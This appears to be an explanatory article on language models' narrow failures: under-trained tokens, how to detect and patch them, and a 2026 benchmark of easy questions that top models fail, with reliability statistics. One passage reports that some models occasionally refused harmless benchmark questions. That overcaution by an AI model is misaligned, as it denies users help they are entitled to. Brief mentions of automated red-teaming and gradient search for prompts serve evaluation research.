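Here η is the step size, pᵢ is the probability the model gave to token i, and yᵢ is 1 if token i came next and 0 otherwise. For a token that never occurs, yᵢ is always 0, so every step pushes uᵢ away from h. The vectors of all unused tokens get nearly the same pushes and end up pointing in nearly the same direction. GPT-2 uses the same vectors for input and output, so its unused tokens are also hard to tell apart as input. In a model with separate input vectors, training adds no information to the input vector of an unused token.

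*Fishing for Magikarp* (2024), by Sander Land and Max Bartolo, presented a way to find these tokens automatically, partly from a model's weights. The search starts from entries that certainly never occurred in training, such as placeholders that pad out the vocabulary, and averages their vectors to get a reference ū. It then calculates for every token

dᵢ = 1 − (uᵢ · ū) / (‖uᵢ‖ ‖ū‖)

and treats the tokens with the smallest d as suspects. As a final check, the researchers ask the model to repeat each suspect. Until then no text has to go through the model, so the search is cheap, but it needs access to the weights.

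A language model's failure on an unused token resembles the eye's blind spot more than most failures of neural networks do. The token's embedding carries almost no information about the string it represents, and the model produces something to fill the gap.

### Bad tokens in newer models

Later models still have such tokens. *Anomalous Tokens in DeepSeek-V3 and r1* (Willison, 2025) describes tests in which DeepSeek's models mistook the token "Nameeee" for an emoji or a mathematical expression. When asked to repeat the Abkhaz word for "population", GPT-5 gave a Malayalam word that apparently means "people". It seems to have learned roughly what the Abkhaz token means but not how to write it.

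*GlitchPatch* (Tang, Qi and colleagues, 2026) tested every token in ten open models, several of them from 2026. Each model had to repeat the token, spell it and count its characters, and between 12% and 19.5% of tokens failed at least one of these tests. This category is much broader than under-trained tokens, because a model that receives a word as one unit can easily miscount its letters, however common the word is. Of the failing tokens, 15% to 29% failed only the counting test. Of two Llama models with the same vocabulary, the larger failed on 12.4% of tokens and the smaller on 17.2%, so many failures depend on the model's general ability as well as on the token. The paper also lists GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5 as affected, but cites only individual user reports, which do not establish that rare tokens caused the failures.

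These failures can affect ordinary requests. When a user wrote "fort awesome" with a space, one model correctly described a library of icons. Without the space, it described a game about building forts.

Deleting the merging rule that creates a bad token makes the tokenizer pass on the token's pieces instead. In two models, this fixed 37% and 41% of the failing tokens but increased the total number of failures, because good tokens depended on the same rules. Once the tokenizer could no longer form "rastructure", it split "Infrastructure" into three pieces, and the model failed on that word too. Tang and colleagues therefore left the tokenizer alone and replaced each bad token with a sequence of other tokens that spells the same text and had passed their tests. This fixed 85% of the failing tokens on average and could not affect text without them. Each new model needs a new replacement list.

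Better tokenizers may prevent some of the problem. *MUTANT* (2025) compared two tokenizers in small Llama models. The one that filled the last tenth of its vocabulary with multi-word phrases, instead of ever rarer fragments, left far fewer under-trained tokens.

### Choosing questions that people find easy

Most mistakes of the strongest models involve common words and ordinary pictures, and nobody can find them by scanning a list of tokens. In 2025 a Google model performed at gold-medal level in the world finals of a university programming contest. Yet in 2026 several leading models failed a question from a new Google test about how many of the mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. Models solve some extremely hard problems but fail some trivial ones, a pattern researchers call a "jagged frontier".

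In *Humanity's First Exam* (2026), Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues began with embarrassing model mistakes that people had shared on social media. They sorted these and similar examples into 23 basic skills, then wrote new questions, each meant to test one skill. A question qualified only if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four tries. It also had to be simple to explain, solvable without special knowledge, and surprising for a leading model to get wrong. They called the 321 qualifying questions "seeds".

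They then wrote four variants of each seed, changing names, the order of clauses or the layout of a picture while keeping the task equally hard. One seed asked for the colour of the second letter of each word in a picture, and a variant asked for the third letter of each word on a neon sign. Each variant had to make at least one of seven models fail. Six seeds were dropped because they did not yield enough variants, leaving 315 families of five prompts.

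Four people tried each seed with pen and paper, and Kelly and colleagues kept the 251 families whose seed at least three of the four solved. They removed 115 of these after an audit found ambiguous questions, wrong reference answers or similar faults. They then dropped one variant from each remaining family, which left 136 families of four, or 544 prompts. They published 112 prompts and kept the rest private so that developers could not train models on them.

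### Sixteen right answers in a row

Each of 18 models answered every prompt six times, without tools. The usual score is the share of single tries that are right. To measure reliability, Kelly and colleagues calculated the chance that four tries drawn from the six are all right. If c of the six are right, this is

C(c, 4) / C(6, 4),

where C(c, 4) is the number of ways to choose four items from c. A single mistake reduces it from 1 to 5/15, or one third. Multiplying the values for the four prompts in a family gives the chance that all sixteen tries are right. A model that makes one mistake in its 24 answers to a family therefore gets 96% on single tries but only 33% on the stricter measure.

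The last column of the table shows the single-try score raised to the sixteenth power, which is what the stricter score would be if errors were independent and equally likely on every prompt.

| Model | Single tries | All sixteen right | All sixteen, if errors were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% | 70% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 86.9% | 65% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 85.8% | 59% |
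| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 83.4% | 59% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% | 49% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% | 34% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% | 23% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 18.6% | 0.2% |

The first five models average 97% on single tries, and on average they got all sixteen right 85.8% of the time. If their errors were independent, that figure would be about 61% (0.97¹⁶), so the errors must cluster on particular prompts. In the most extreme case, a model would always fail 3% of the prompts and never fail the others. If no two of the bad prompts were in the same family, 12% of the families would contain one, and the model would get all sixteen right in the other 88%, which is close to the observed average.

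GPT-6.2 Astra's errors were the most consistent. Giving it four tries at each prompt instead of one raised its score only from 97.8% to 97.9%, so it failed about 11 of the 544 prompts almost every time and rarely failed the rest. Weaker models were less consistent. Averaged over all 18 models, about half of the shortfall from a perfect score came from prompts that a model always failed, and half from prompts it sometimes got right.

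The failures recur, but each is narrow. Among the 12 best models, 61% to 85% of the four-prompt families with any error had errors on only one prompt. A model that fails one prompt is only slightly more likely than usual to fail the others in its family. If a model could not count, it would fail whole families of counting questions, so its blind spot must be something more specific, such as a certain arrangement of overlapping objects.

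Different models also tend to fail the same prompts. In families where at least three models made errors, the prompt with the most failures accounted for 61% of the failed tries on average, compared with 43% if each model's errors had fallen on a random prompt. In one family about spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models failed the same prompt, giving 78 wrong answers in 108 tries, while the other three prompts had 11 failures in 324 tries. This resembles the way adversarial examples transfer between models, though nobody searched for a small change that would cause these errors. A wrong reference answer would produce the same pattern, but this family had passed the manual audit.

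Some failures are refusals or cut-off answers rather than mistakes of understanding. Anthropic's models occasionally refused harmless questions, and a single refusal counts against a whole family. Counting refusals and cut-off answers as correct would raise Claude Opus 5.5 from 63.0% to 67.4%, still far behind the leaders.

### Pictures, and why more reasoning helps little

A language model sorted the wrong answers by cause and attributed 73% of them to visual perception. The most common errors were misjudging a position, direction or path (31% of all wrong answers) and miscounting objects (23%). In more than half of the counting errors, the answer was very close, usually off by one. The tested models repeatedly made mistakes with hidden or overlapping objects, such as keys bunched on a ring. A second model from another company chose the same cause in 84% of cases and attributed 72% of the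 wrong answers to visual perception.

The share of visual errors depends partly on the make-up of the test, since 58% of the prompts include a picture. It would be different in ordinary use, where most requests may contain no picture. But models also failed questions with pictures about twice as often as questions without them.

Another 8% of wrong answers involved a familiar question with a changed detail, such as a well-known riddle without its usual constraint, or a false assumption that the model accepted. Ullman had found the same kind of error with altered optical illusions.

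Most of the models can be set to reason more or less before they answer. For Gemini 4 Carbon, switching from low to high effort raised the stricter score on mathematical and step-by-step tasks from 55.1% to 97.5%, but on vision tasks only from 66.8% to 69.9%. Averaged over the 18 models, the gain was 29.7 points for logical deduction and 1.9 points for counting objects. A plausible reason is that reasoning can catch a mistake in a chain of steps but cannot restore a detail that the model's vision encoder has lost, as happened with CLIP. Kelly and colleagues did not test where in these models the errors arise.

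More reasoning does not help every model. Gemini 4 Neon used more than ten times as much reasoning at its highest effort setting as at its lowest, but its overall score did not change significantly.

### Easy for whom?

People got 90.8% of the final seed questions right, below the top models' 96% to 98% on single tries. The comparison favours people, because the researchers had removed the questions that people found hard and kept those that had made some model fail. Before the hard questions were removed, people got 80.3% right. The people had no calculators or other tools, and the reviewer attributed all 50 of their errors on the final seeds to their own mistakes, not to faulty questions.

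Different tasks were hard for people and for models. On the 315 original seeds, people did worst on mathematical and step-by-step tasks (76%) and best on vision (84%). On the final seeds, the models did best on the mathematical tasks (98%) and worst on vision (83%). When asked to list the capital letters in a sentence, three of four people left one out or added one. Three of four also named a real treaty when asked about an event that had never happened, so people accept false assumptions too.

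Nobody tested whether one person would get all sixteen answers in a family right. If people's errors were independent, a person with 90.8% accuracy would do so about 21% of the time, less often than 17 of the 18 models. The true figure is probably higher, because some people may be much more careful than others. People make more errors overall, but a person who miscounts letters can usually find the mistake by checking again, while GPT-6.2 Astra gave wrong answers to its few bad prompts on nearly every try. This persistence makes the models' errors look like blind spots.

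The models did no better on the questions that people found easiest. They averaged 89% on the 86 seeds that all four people solved and 93% on the 50 that three people solved. Limiting the test to those 86 families barely changed the difference between the models' best and most reliable performance.

### How long the failures last

Kelly and colleagues collected the questions between May and July 2026. Two of the 18 models came out in the last week of collection, and the other 16 came out later. These new models got most of the questions right, although their predecessors had got them wrong. GPT-5.5, which was used in selecting the questions, answered 84.5% of single tries correctly when tested again, while GPT-6.2 Astra answered 97.8%. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 83.6% and Gemini 4 Carbon 95.6%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 60.0% and Claude Sonnet 5.5 91.7%.

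About six in seven of the errors disappeared in the months between GPT-5.5 and GPT-6.2 Astra. Greater general ability evidently removes many blind spots of this kind, whereas small perturbations still fool image classifiers after a decade of work. But some failures survived in every new model, and these are good evidence of a lasting weakness, because nobody had chosen the questions to catch those particular models.

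The improvement is probably smaller than it looks. The researchers searched for the weaknesses of older models, as with the picture pairs chosen to confuse the original CLIP, and a newer model may have different ones. A fair comparison would select new questions using GPT-6.2 Astra and its contemporaries, and count how many candidate questions the researchers had to write for each failure they found.

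The scores also don't measure how often models fail in everyday use. Every prompt had made some model fail, so the test overstates the error rate on ordinary easy questions, perhaps by a great deal. Many of the pictures came from Google's image generator, which can leave odd details. But people did best on the vision questions, and OpenAI's models did better on them than Google's did.

### Tests written by language models

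Language models can write test questions much faster than people can. In 2022 Ethan Perez and colleagues had one model write questions for a chatbot with 280 billion parameters, and a classifier found tens of thousands of offensive replies among the answers. Later that year, Perez and another group of colleagues had a model write 154 sets of questions to test how language models behave. Human reviewers agreed with 90% to 100% of the answers the model had marked as correct.

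A few errors in the answer key matter little when the tested model fails often, but they can account for most of the reported failures of a very accurate one. Suppose a model writes 1,000 questions and gives wrong reference answers to 50, while the tested model gets 20 wrong. An automatic comparison will report about 70 failures, of which about 50 are false alarms. People make such mistakes too, as the 115 families removed in Kelly and colleagues' audit show. A language model that reviewed the answers marked wrong in the final test still flagged 3% as possibly correct. Good models keep "failing" questions with wrong reference answers, so these questions make up a growing share of the remaining failures as models improve.

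This problem doesn't arise when a program can check the answers exactly. Tang and colleagues knew how each token is spelled, so their tests needed no judge. To see how many of the reported failures matter in practice, they sampled 2,000 bad tokens in each of five models and used them in questions about names, in copying tasks and in computer code. The models failed at least one of these tasks for 71% of the tokens. Replacing the tokens raised average accuracy from 45% to 68%, so many of the errors had other causes or needed a better replacement.

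The token search is also exhaustive, since a vocabulary is a finite list, but it tests tokens one at a time. One of the models has 248,320 tokens, which can form more than 60 billion ordered pairs, and there are far more possible questions than that. Anyone searching among questions therefore has to choose which kinds to test. JaggedBench, a 2026 system that Kelly and colleagues mention, automatically searches for weaknesses in reasoning by altering hard problems such as those in mathematics competitions. These differ from the easy visual questions on which the strongest models now make most of their errors.

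If a model's weights are available, a gradient can guide the search. Rumbelow and Watkins came across their strange tokens while building a program that searches for a prompt leading to a chosen reply. Unlike a pixel, a token cannot change by a small amount, so a step along the gradient usually ends at a vector that corresponds to no token. Their program had to keep pulling the search back toward real tokens. It did not look for realistic prompts, and many failures found this way may never occur in normal use.

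A language model that writes tests may also share the blind spots of the model it is testing, as two image encoders can. If it miscounts overlapping keys in a photograph, it will record the wrong number as the correct answer, and a model that makes the same mistake will pass. If a program draws the keys instead, the correct number is known, but the drawings may lack the clutter that makes photographs difficult. Tests written by people have gaps too. Kelly and colleagues wrote questions about analogies, probability and dates, but none of those question families passed the filters, so the finished test doesn't measure how reliably models handle them.
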